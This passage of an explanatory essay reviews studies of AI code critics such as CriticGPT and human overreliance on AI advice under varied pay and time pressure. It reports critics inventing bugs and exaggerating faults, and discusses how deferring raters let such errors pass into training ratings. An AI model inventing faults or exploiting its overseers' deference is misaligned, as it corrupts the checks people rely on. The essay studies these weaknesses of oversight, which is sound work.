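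CriticGPT's full critique of the /safedir function illustrates what contractors had to sort out. Besides the correct warning about `startswith`, it objected that the function opened files only for reading and that it printed error messages which might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstated how serious these other issues were. A careful contractor would delete the complaint about reading, because the user never asked to write to files. The complaint about error messages is fair but exaggerated, so the best response is to tone it down. Since contractors seldom reworded comments, they probably left some exaggerations in place and deleted some fair points because of their wording.

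The deletions suggest that many contractors read the comments, but not necessarily that they checked them. A contractor can delete whatever sounds implausible and keep the rest, which works badly when she doesn't know the subject. In another sample, CriticGPT criticised an encryption program for the name under which it imported a library and for discarding a tag that proves a message is authentic. At least one of its comments on that program was invented, and a contractor who had never used the library would struggle to tell which.

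The reason contractors added so little is less clear. The critic may have already listed most of what they would have found, or they may have stopped looking once the form was full.

### Did people improve on the critic?

Other contractors compared the finished critiques, four at a time for the same program, without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred an assisted contractor's critique to an unassisted contractor's 60.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The published range of 58.0 to 62.8% is a 69% interval. A 95% interval would run from about 56 to 65%, so the improvement is probably real but modest.

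OpenAI announced this result by saying that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure measures another contractor's preference, and contractors may prefer a thorough-looking list even when some of it is wrong.

CriticGPT working alone beat unassisted contractors slightly more often, 62.8% of the time. Assisted contractors' critiques were much more comprehensive (less likely to omit a serious problem) than unassisted contractors' critiques, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. If the assisted contractors had searched as hard as they did without help and added whatever CriticGPT missed, they should have done better than CriticGPT alone. Either they searched less, mostly found the same bugs, or deleted about as many correct comments as they added.

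Contractors assisted by the critic removed some of its mistakes. They invented fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than the critic did alone, but more of both than contractors working without it.

All the programs in this comparison had a bug that an earlier rater had already caught. That makes it a poor test of overreliance, because the most worrying case is when the critic invents a fault in a correct program and the rater believes it. The team also didn't train a model on ratings from assisted contractors, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, and acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent errors of its own.

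The team could also make the critic more or less talkative. Their search method forces the critic to quote a piece of code and comment on it, keeps the most promising continuations, and repeats this until it has 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages

where a larger m favours longer critiques. Depending on m, CriticGPT averaged between two and five comments. Longer critiques caught more bugs and contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which length would be best for raters, and the answer probably depends on the time available. If each comment takes four minutes to check, five comments fill a 20-minute cap before the rater has looked for anything herself.

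### The answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI's contractors re-rated answers that had once been rated "flawless". They substantially lowered the ratings of 24% of these answers when given a critique that reported a problem, compared with 6% when given no critique.

The critic may not have quadrupled the number of mistakes that a second reader catches, because it also selected the answers behind the higher figure. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unaided reader would have marked down, that reader would also have marked down 24% of the flagged answers. Selection would then explain the entire difference. If the critic flagged half of the answers, selection could explain a rate of at most 12%, and the critique itself must have caused the rest of the increase. McAleese and colleagues give no flagging rate alongside these results.

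The part of the drop in ratings that selection doesn't explain could come from contractors catching real mistakes or deferring to the critic. A contractor who reads that an answer contains a mistake might look at the right sentence and see it, or she might believe a confident explanation that she can't verify. Both lower the rating, and the team couldn't tell them apart because it had no independent record of which answers were wrong.

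Contractors didn't substantially lower their ratings for 76% of the flagged answers, so they must have rejected some of the criticisms or thought them minor. The two groups also answered slightly different questions. Contractors with a critique said whether it had identified a serious problem, which invited them to judge the critic's claim, while the others rated the answer again.

Some of the extra downgrades probably reflected real problems, because CriticGPT found many deliberately inserted bugs that contractors had missed. But most of these answers weren't code, and CriticGPT was trained to criticise code. When the team focused on answers whose critiques scored highly on its reward model, contractors confirmed more problems and the critiques contained fewer invented ones. This is mildly reassuring about the critic, although the reward model was trained on contractors' judgements of critiques.

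### Twenty minutes, without running the code

In an OpenAI experiment, contractors saw pairs of solutions to competition problems and had to pick the working one without running the code. OpenAI knew which solution worked. The contractors had 20 minutes, and some of them saw a critique of each solution.

The critiques gave no significant help. Contractors who had them did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

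McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems. They had to sample from ChatGPT many times to get working solutions, but they took only one critique of each solution, from an early critic that didn't use the search method and usually couldn't find the bugs.

Unhelpful critiques can use up a rater's time. In the search model from earlier, a rater with a 5% chance per minute of finding a bug finds 63% of bugs in 20 minutes. If she spends six of those minutes on two useless critiques, she finds 50%. The experiment showed no such drop, perhaps because contractors soon learned to ignore the critiques, or because reading them took less than six minutes.

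A critic should help most when raters have too little time to find bugs themselves, but this trial doesn't test that very well because everyone had the same 20 minutes and the critiques were seldom useful. Contractors also couldn't run the code, so they couldn't try a failing input that a critique suggested, which is often the quickest way to check a claim.

### Summaries, at an hourly rate

Two years earlier, OpenAI had tried critics on an easier task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. A typical faulty summary said that a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

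OpenAI paid these contractors by the hour and set no time limit. It told them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. When they had help from a model, they saw up to eight of its critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could click on a critique to use it and then edit the text.

| | Without help | With the model's critiques |
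| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written summaries in which contractors found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted faults that contractors found | 27% | 45% |
| Contractors' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The last three rows cover summaries that other contractors had written to be misleading, with a fault that was hard to spot. These rows are better evidence because the person who wrote each summary knew what was wrong with it and judged whether the critiques were valid. For the model-written summaries, part of the rise from 54% to 78% could come from contractors wrongly criticising good summaries.

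The share of critiques that were valid barely changed, but the contractors submitted many more of them, so the number of invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39. Whether the additional critiques help overall depends on how the laboratory uses them. If a single false criticism is enough to reject an answer, the additional invalid critiques could easily cancel part of the benefit.

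Contractors edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used. These contractors had to choose a critique before it counted, whereas CriticGPT's comments counted unless someone removed them. On average, they used roughly one suggestion per summary out of as many as eight. The low edit rate need not mean they deferred to the model, because a contractor has little reason to rewrite a suggestion she picked because she agreed with it. But she could also have picked it because the model placed it at the top of the list with a high score.

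Help hardly changed how long the contractors took. In an earlier round, they averaged 6.27 minutes and 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 5.82 minutes and 1.06 critiques with four suggestions, and 6.26 minutes and 1.31 critiques with eight.

### Did a critic make people check less?

The effort model predicted that a rater with a critic would stop looking sooner. Total time is a crude test of this, because a contractor with eight suggestions has to read them, and writing up each extra fault took about a minute. If she still finishes in the same time, she has saved time either by clicking instead of typing or by reading less of the original text.

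Contractors with help wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as contractors without it, which is another hint that they searched less. They submitted about 50% more critiques overall, but the number they took from the model was about equal to the number that unassisted contractors found. Some of the missing critiques, though, were presumably about faults that the model had mentioned first.

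Saunders and colleagues had originally tried having contractors compare answers, which is closer to ordinary rating. Critiques did make contractors faster at this task. The team measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five people. Critiques written by people made a single contractor more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The effort model would predict faster decisions with little or no gain in accuracy, although a good critique can also save time without any loss of care by showing a rater where to look.

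However, Saunders' contractors found 45% of planted faults with a critic and 27% without one, even though they still wrote some critiques of their own when they had it. This contradicts the strictest form of the prediction. In the smooth version of the model, a rater who has a critic but still does some checking herself finds no more faults than she would alone. The result fits better with people who make one pass through the text whatever the critic has found.

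The contractors also had unusually little reason to cut back on effort, because they were paid hourly and told to be thorough. A rater on a fixed fee might stop reading once the model had pointed out a plausible fault. Neither OpenAI study varied pay, quotas or time caps, so neither shows how large that difference would be. The 50-minute median for CriticGPT combines contractors who had the critic with those who didn't.

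### Later experiments

In a later experiment, code reviewers who had help from a model didn't find more of the important faults. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 people, 28 of them working as professional developers, to review small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 faults in the programs, from duplicated code to a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Some reviews began with a blank page, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that listed every planted fault and that the developers believed was automated.

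| Starting point | Median share of planted faults in the final review | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Review listing every planted fault | 100% | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If the developers had searched independently of ChatGPT and as well as they did alone, the final reviews should have contained roughly 71%, but they contained 50%. The sample is small, and the researchers' regression is compatible with anything from ChatGPT's review halving the odds of finding a fault to doubling them. Even doubled odds would give only about 67%, so the developers probably didn't search independently at full effort.

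Some of the shortfall could be because ChatGPT mostly found faults that developers would have noticed anyway. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) makes such heavy overlap seem less likely. On 179 real changes from GitHub, ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made, and about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. This comparison is only suggestive, because reviewers on real projects comment on different things from people looking for planted faults.

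A better explanation may be that ChatGPT's review influenced where the developers looked. Those who started from it mostly commented on the same places and together covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started from nothing. They didn't save time, and the increase in the table isn't statistically significant, so they may have put in just as much effort but spent it reading and checking comments. The effort model leaves this out because it assumes that reading the critic's comments takes no effort.

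On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. Many of these issues were true but trivial, so keeping them was not necessarily overreliance. Two other developers rated ChatGPT's additional points as less severe than the planted faults. When the supplied review listed every planted fault, the developers kept almost all of it and still took as long, which suggests that they weren't simply approving the list. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers should see an automatic review only after finishing their own.

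Developers may not like working in that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed its review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. The developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Contracted raters seldom know the code, so they might be especially likely to want an early review and to be swayed by it.

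People with long experience of paid annotation can improve on a critic in some subjects. For *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the ten-minute programming experiment, recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators. The graduates answered 64 hard multiple-choice questions in each subject, first with a model's answers to help them, and later with its critiques of those answers too.

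Adding the critiques raised the annotators' score on mathematics by one or two questions out of 64, depending on the model, and their score in English by five with the smaller model. The annotators were also 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the critiques they had read, so they weren't just copying. These gains are small for so few questions. The nominal limit was 20 minutes a question, but the annotators averaged more than that on mathematics. They could do so because the deadline applied to a whole package of questions, and they could divide the time as they liked. A vendor that enforces its limit on every task might not see the same result.

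Critics have improved a great deal since CriticGPT. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor at OpenAI that can search the whole repository and run code. They write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer deliberately overlooks some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. The team wants it to report a problem only if

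P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose a real bug would cost $50, checking the report costs $10 and a false alarm does another $5 of damage. The reviewer should then speak up if it is more than about 27% sure. The formula charges for checking whether or not the person actually checks. A rater who keeps every comment unread avoids that cost, and the false reports go straight into the ratings.

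At OpenAI, developers change their own code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments, though some may do so because it is easier than arguing with it. But a critic this capable would probably do better than CriticGPT on the competition problems, where CriticGPT's main obstacle was that it couldn't find the bugs.

A critic might also make people more willing to skip their own check. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk, because a team could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites the controlled experiment with 29 developers when it warns against trusting automatic reviews too much. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. The developers had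 found useful ways to deal with the other main problems of AI review, such as inaccurate comments, but not with overreliance.

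## Do pay and time pressure make people defer more to AI advice?

OpenAI's experiments with critics didn't vary pay or time limits. Other researchers have varied them in studies where people received AI advice on simpler tasks, such as reading tables and solving mazes. As recently as 2025, Holstein and colleagues wrote that the effect of incentives on people who decide alongside AI "remains largely unexplored".

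### When rejecting advice takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker marked ten figures as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one.

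Those workers accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to mark a figure as incorrect, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

People can therefore accept more AI suggestions, and more wrong ones, without becoming less accurate. If the AI is right with probability p, and people accept a share R of its right suggestions and a share W of its wrong ones, then

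accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

Suppose extra work raises both R, the rate at which people accept correct advice, and W, the rate at which they accept wrong advice, by five percentage points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by four points, even though people catch fewer of its errors. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven figures, only three of which were right, so the same change would have lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in their study. A laboratory that employs raters to catch a critic's errors needs to measure W separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same or rise even when W increases a lot.

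Rejecting a suggestion probably takes more work when judging code than it did in this experiment. A rater who must document faults line by line has to write a lot to reject a program and very little to approve it. OpenAI's pre-filled form similarly made it easier to keep the critic's comments. Beck and colleagues found only a weak tendency to avoid the small effort of typing one number, so the effect could be larger for code.

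The researchers also offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. An average worker could expect to gain only 7.5 pence on top of a fee of £1.95, and many may have thought they had no chance of winning. Some of the errors were also too hard for them. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bug in an unfamiliar library is more like the second type of error, which a larger bonus wouldn't necessarily have helped workers catch.

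### Paying people to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it isn't worth the effort. They tested this with mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as that of people working alone.

People accepted more wrong suggestions when the mazes were larger. When the AI also highlighted its proposed path, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, because they could see where the path went through a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check and didn't reduce the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. In a small exploratory test, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

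In another experiment, 114 people solved the largest mazes, earning one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. But on the scale of the researchers' statistical models, highlighting the path reduced overreliance more than twice as much as the higher pay did.

Checking the AI's answer was worth much less than the full bonus. At the higher rate of 50 cents per maze, someone who copies an AI that is right 80% of the time earns 40 cents per maze on average, and someone who solves every maze earns 50. Checking is therefore worth at most 10 cents per maze at that rate, and at most a fifth of a cent at the lower rate. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would be worth at most one cent per maze even with the 50-cent bonus.

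The maze results should apply fairly well to a bug report that a rater can test quickly. If the report is that /safedir_backup/keys.txt gets past the check in the /safedir function, she can try that path, much as the maze-solvers could look for the wall. A vague warning about poor structure is more like the written directions. But we can learn little from the experiment about bugs that the critic misses. A wrong exit always came with a path that someone could check, but when the critic lists no faults, the rater has nothing specific to test and has to search the whole program herself.

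### Why pay can also increase deference

Paying people for accuracy can either increase or reduce their reliance on an algorithm's advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) studied almost 1,500 people who estimated prices with help from an algorithm. Some earned a fixed sum, some earned more for better estimates, and others competed for a prize. People relied on the algorithm more when their pay depended on performance. Earlier experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) found that incentives reduced reliance, apparently because they encouraged people to put effort into their own judgement even though the algorithm's was better.

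The results of the price and maze experiments are compatible. A person who wants to be right should check advice when checking is easy and reliable, and follow it when she can't check it and it is more likely to be right than her own judgment. People could trace a path through a maze, but they presumably had no comparable way to verify an estimated price. Code raters face both situations. A rater paid a bonus for accuracy might run the input that a critic predicts will crash the program, but accept its warning about an encryption library she has never used.

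A rater might also misjudge which adviser knows more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, choosing questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. People could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

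In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% |
| No AI, ten cents at stake | 27% | 39% |
| AI advice, no money at stake | 7% | 1% |
| AI advice, ten cents at stake | 14% | 7% |

The incentive doubled accuracy among people who saw the advice, but they were still right only half as often as people who didn't see it. They also lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people who had no AI. In an earlier experiment, where people chose whether to ask the AI, the same incentive reduced requests from an average of 5.27 to 4.53 out of six.

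Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so it was reasonable for them to follow its advice. Code raters are unlikely to overrely on a critic this much, because they can run the program and a critic that is usually wrong wouldn't stay in use for long. People's reluctance to decline may apply more widely. OpenAI's contractors could decline tasks they didn't understand, but a critic's confident explanation might persuade a rater to judge a program she would otherwise have passed to someone else.

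Very large rewards may not solve the problem either. Enke and colleagues tested several biases with more than a month's income at stake, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number seen first. The reward did not come close to eliminating anchoring. The experiment did not involve AI advice, but a critic's verdict could also act as an anchor.

Pay can also affect what people do with good advice. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* describes a 2024 experiment in which medical students earned a flat fee for prescribing, earned more for each treatment, or lost money if they prescribed too many treatments. AI help reduced unnecessary treatment by up to 62% among students who faced the penalty, and its effect on diagnostic accuracy also depended on how students were paid. Paying raters for each bug they report would similarly give them a reason to keep the critic's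 false positives.

### What a timer does

People under time pressure might accept advice because they can't check it, or they might make more mistakes of their own. Two experiments show these effects separately.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 online workers to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules. Everyone worked for 20 minutes. Half also saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien, but they could go over it. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a worse but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. An acceptable medicine earned half a point, so a person who always copied the AI would score 0.70 on average.

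In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could ask ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. Some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the others had no time limit.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
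| **Alien medicines** | | |
| Wrong or second-best advice accepted | 41% | 59% |
| Score with AI advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Score without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| **Puzzles** | | |
| Wrong advice followed after asking | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Right advice followed after asking | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Correct answers with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Correct answers without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |

With the alien medicines, people under time pressure accepted much more bad advice, but their scores hardly fell. With the puzzles, people under time pressure followed wrong advice about as often as they did without it, but got far fewer answers right. Time pressure therefore caused overreliance in the medicine experiment and not in the puzzle experiment, the opposite of what accuracy alone would suggest.

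The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. The medicine suggestions were already on the screen, so copying one saved time. To get advice on a puzzle, people had to open a chat, ask and read the reply, which used up some of their 30 seconds. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as a wrong answer, and some people may have run out before they could enter the advice. A pre-filled critique is closer to the medicine suggestions. A rater in a hurry might skip a critic that she has to consult in another window.

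In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the increase in overreliance on the medicine task was smaller and could have been chance. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and their acceptance of bad advice rose from 51% to 56% with the timer. But people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. If code raters behave similarly, careful checking may not return immediately when a vendor relaxes a tight time limit.

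The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the task people have to rush. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. Shortening that last step usually made people rely on the advice less, presumably because they had no time to reconsider. A rater who has reached her own verdict with a minute left might ignore a correct critique for the same reason.

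These tasks took about a minute and, for the medicines, all the necessary information was on the screen. Code raters often need to look up a library or find out how other parts of a project use a function, which makes a full check much harder to finish within a time limit. Time pressure could therefore increase deference more for them. The timer in the medicine experiment was also only a recommendation, whereas a contractor who runs over may lose pay or be removed from the project. But running one failing input can settle some disputes about code faster than thinking about them.

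*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* varies both time limits and pay, which should help to separate their effects. According to its registration, the experiment was due to run from 30 September to 7 October 2026, with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Its results don't seem to have been published yet.

### When deferring is the sensible choice

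On the medicine task, people under time pressure scored 0.51 without AI and 0.74 with its advice. They would have scored 0.70 by simply copying its suggestions. Deferring more therefore looks like a reasonable response to having less time, even though it meant accepting more bad suggestions.

The same can be true of code. Suppose 40% of programs have a bug, and a rater has a 5% chance per minute of finding it and never reports one that isn't there. After ten minutes, her verdicts are right 76% of the time. If the critic's verdicts are right 80% of the time, she should defer to it under a ten-minute cap. Her accuracy matches the critic's at about 14 minutes. With 30 minutes, her own verdicts are right 91% of the time, and deferring would make them less accurate.

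But she has options besides copying the critic or ignoring it. Say the critic correctly identifies the bug in 75% of faulty programs and reports a nonexistent bug in one-sixth of sound programs, so it is right 80% of the time overall. The table compares four ways to spend up to ten minutes, assuming that a quick test shows whether a reported bug is real.

| What the rater does | Correct verdicts |
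| --- | --- |
| Ignores the critic and searches | 76% |
| Accepts every verdict from the critic | 80% |
| Accepts reported bugs, and searches if there are none | 84% |
| Tests reported bugs, and searches if there are none | 94% |

Most of the improvement over deferring comes from testing the reports. Being able to run code gives raters an advantage over people estimating prices or recalling a film. If the reports concern maintainability or an unfamiliar library, a quick test may not show whether they are right, and the rater is back to 84% at best.

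Deferring also harms the laboratory, though not the rater, by hiding which verdicts are doubtful. In this example, if she searches without seeing the critic's verdict, the two verdicts agree on about two-thirds of programs, and those shared verdicts are right 91% of the time. When they disagree, the critic is right only slightly more than half the time. The laboratory could use the disagreements to decide which programs need a second look, even though the rater is less accurate than the critic. If she copies the critic to improve her own accuracy, the disagreements disappear.

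## Do developers who must live with the code check it more carefully?

A contractor who repeats a critic's mistake will probably never learn what harm it caused, but a developer sometimes finds out. Suppose a developer accepts the /safedir function from an AI assistant and adds it to her company's file-sharing service, and months later a customer opens /safedir_backup/keys.txt. She may have to get out of bed to repair the service, work out who has seen the keys, and explain to her colleagues how she missed the fault. The project's history records that she added the line. Even if nobody exploits the fault, she may have to understand the function well enough to change it next year. A contractor who approved the same function would risk a withheld payment or a closed account only if an auditor noticed the fault.

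Many developers also care what their colleagues think. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) describes engineers who felt accountable to their team for the quality of its code, under something like a social contract. One wanted to do the right thing, but also to be recognized for his standards.

### Why the consequences may never reach her

Some faults surface only after people have moved on. Suppose a developer will stay responsible for some code for another two years on average, a fault in it will take four years on average to surface, and neither event becomes more or less likely as time passes. The chance that the fault surfaces while she is still responsible is

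2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3

If her colleagues blame the reviewer or the AI tool half of the time, the chance that she takes the blame drops to one in six, or 17%. That is barely higher than the share of a typical OpenAI contractor's comparison tasks that a second person reviewed, which was 14%. But the leak would still hurt her far more than one bad rating would hurt a contractor, and an auditor may overlook the bad rating.

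A crash on ordinary input might surface within a week, when the developer will almost certainly still be there. Expecting to live with the code should therefore make developers careful about obvious faults first. It gives them less reason to look for subtle ones like the `startswith` comparison, which raters also tend to miss.

Developers also have reasons to hope that the code is right. A developer who rejects a function has to write it herself or ask for another version, and her feature may miss its deadline. A rater who rejects it may have to document the fault but has no feature waiting. Colleagues can also be reluctant to criticise each other. The engineers that Alami et al. studied valued harmony with their peers as well as accountability, whereas a rater doesn't have to worry about offending a language model.

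Even inside a company, reviewers may know little about the change they are reviewing. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* reports that the problems with ordinary reviews at WirelessCar included frequent switching between tasks and too little information about the change.

### Experiments with nothing to maintain

Participants in laboratory studies write or review code that nobody will use. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), people given an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

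They were wrongly confident in their code, so higher stakes might not have fixed the problem, since people who think their code is safe have little reason to keep checking it. The assistants of 2022 were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect has probably changed, but people can still be wrongly confident in better code.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues is the closest match to a rater with a critic. The developers reviewed short, unfamiliar programs that they would never have to maintain, such as a maze generator and a game of tic-tac-toe. Those who started from ChatGPT's review focused on the lines it mentioned, but they did not save time or find more of the planted faults.

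Developers who started from scratch reported an average of 7.7 problems per review. Those who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8, but 7.1 of these came from ChatGPT, so they added only about 4.7 of their own. ChatGPT had already listed some problems that they would have found themselves, so only part of the difference could reflect less effort spent looking for new ones.

The developers didn't seem to notice how much they had missed. Tufano and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence in each review from 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 without an automatic review, 3.7 with one from ChatGPT and 3.8 with one that listed every planted fault, but the differences were not significant. Developers who typically missed half of the planted faults were therefore about as confident as those who reported nearly all of them. Without the complete list, developers found every planted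 fault in only 12 of 48 reviews.

Existing comments can help reviewers instead of distracting them. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and others, in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without comments from a previous review. The comments helped participants find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. A critic could help in the same way if it points out one fault and the reader then looks for others like it.

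### Maintainers in their own projects

The best evidence on developers with much more at stake comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers supplied real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Another developer usually reviewed the result before it joined the project. METR paid the participants $150 an hour.

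The developers were demanding users of AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code it generated in Cursor, the editor most of them used. When asked afterwards, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. All of them said they had to change it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One complained about having to fix its style and conventions, and another said he did a lot of simplifying.

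But we can't tell from the trial how many bad suggestions the developers accepted, because nobody had planted faults. They could also reject correct code because it was in the wrong place or too complicated. And the models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Equally careful developers would probably accept more of what a current model writes, because more of it is right.

In screen recordings of 44 tasks on which the developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, the average length in the trial. OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each critique of a program they would never see again. The comparison is rough, because the developers' figure leaves out testing and debugging, and a contractor had to understand the program and write up its faults. Still, people with a stake in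 the code don't necessarily spend longer checking it than people hired to check it.

Each minute a maintainer spends checking is probably more useful than a contractor's, though. One developer in the trial explained that the model had no information about an odd case of backwards compatibility that required a particular line to stay. A contractor couldn't have known this either, however much she earned or however long she looked. The trial can't show that future responsibility made these developers careful, because they also knew the code well, expected a colleague to review their work and earned a good hourly rate, so they lost no pay by taking longer.

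Despite their experience, the developers also misjudged how the AI affected their speed. They took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use it, but after the study they estimated that it had made them 20% faster. Lost time is easier to notice than a hidden bug, and the developers had good reason to save time. If they could still be this wrong about their own speed, they may not learn from years of maintaining code how often they miss an assistant's mistakes.

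METR has since repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). It considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason.

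The new trial paid only $50 an hour. METR thinks the lower rate probably added to the problem by affecting who took part, although it thinks developers' attachment to AI contributed more. Vendors that cut their rates may also change who does the rating and how hard each person works. METR's update doesn't compare how carefully people checked AI code at the two rates.

In March, METR (2026) published a more direct comparison between tests and the judgment of maintainers, the people who look after a project. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. The models that wrote them date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work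 after feedback.

The projects had solved these problems long before, so the maintainers wouldn't have to live with the fixes, yet they still applied high standards. Knowledge of a project and the habit of protecting it may therefore matter even when the reviewer has no stake in a particular change. But METR didn't ask contractors to judge the same fixes, and contractors might have rejected many of them too.

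### What developers do with a critic's comments

At OpenAI, as reported earlier, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from its automatic reviewer. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues kept 89% of ChatGPT's points. The two numbers measure different decisions, so the gap between them doesn't show that people who own the code are harder to persuade. Developers can keep a comment in a review without doing any work, but they have to change the program to act on one. They can also agree with a comment and decide that the problem isn't worth fixing.

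The comparison does suggest how the same critic could lead developers and raters to different errors. If a critic invents a fault, a developer who believes it has to write a repair, and she may discover while doing so that nothing was wrong. A rater who leaves the comment on the form doesn't write a repair, so she misses that chance to discover the mistake. If the critic reports nothing, both have an excuse to stop checking, and the developer has an extra reason to stop because she can then finish her task.

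Surveys offer little evidence on how often people check AI code. METR (2026), a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, asked how they review AI output, but the report analyses only their productivity and leaves those answers for later. In the METR trial, the 75% who said they read every line were probably 12 people.

### A company that set out to double its output

Some developers face a target much like a vendor's quota. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review, and merging it adds the change to the project.

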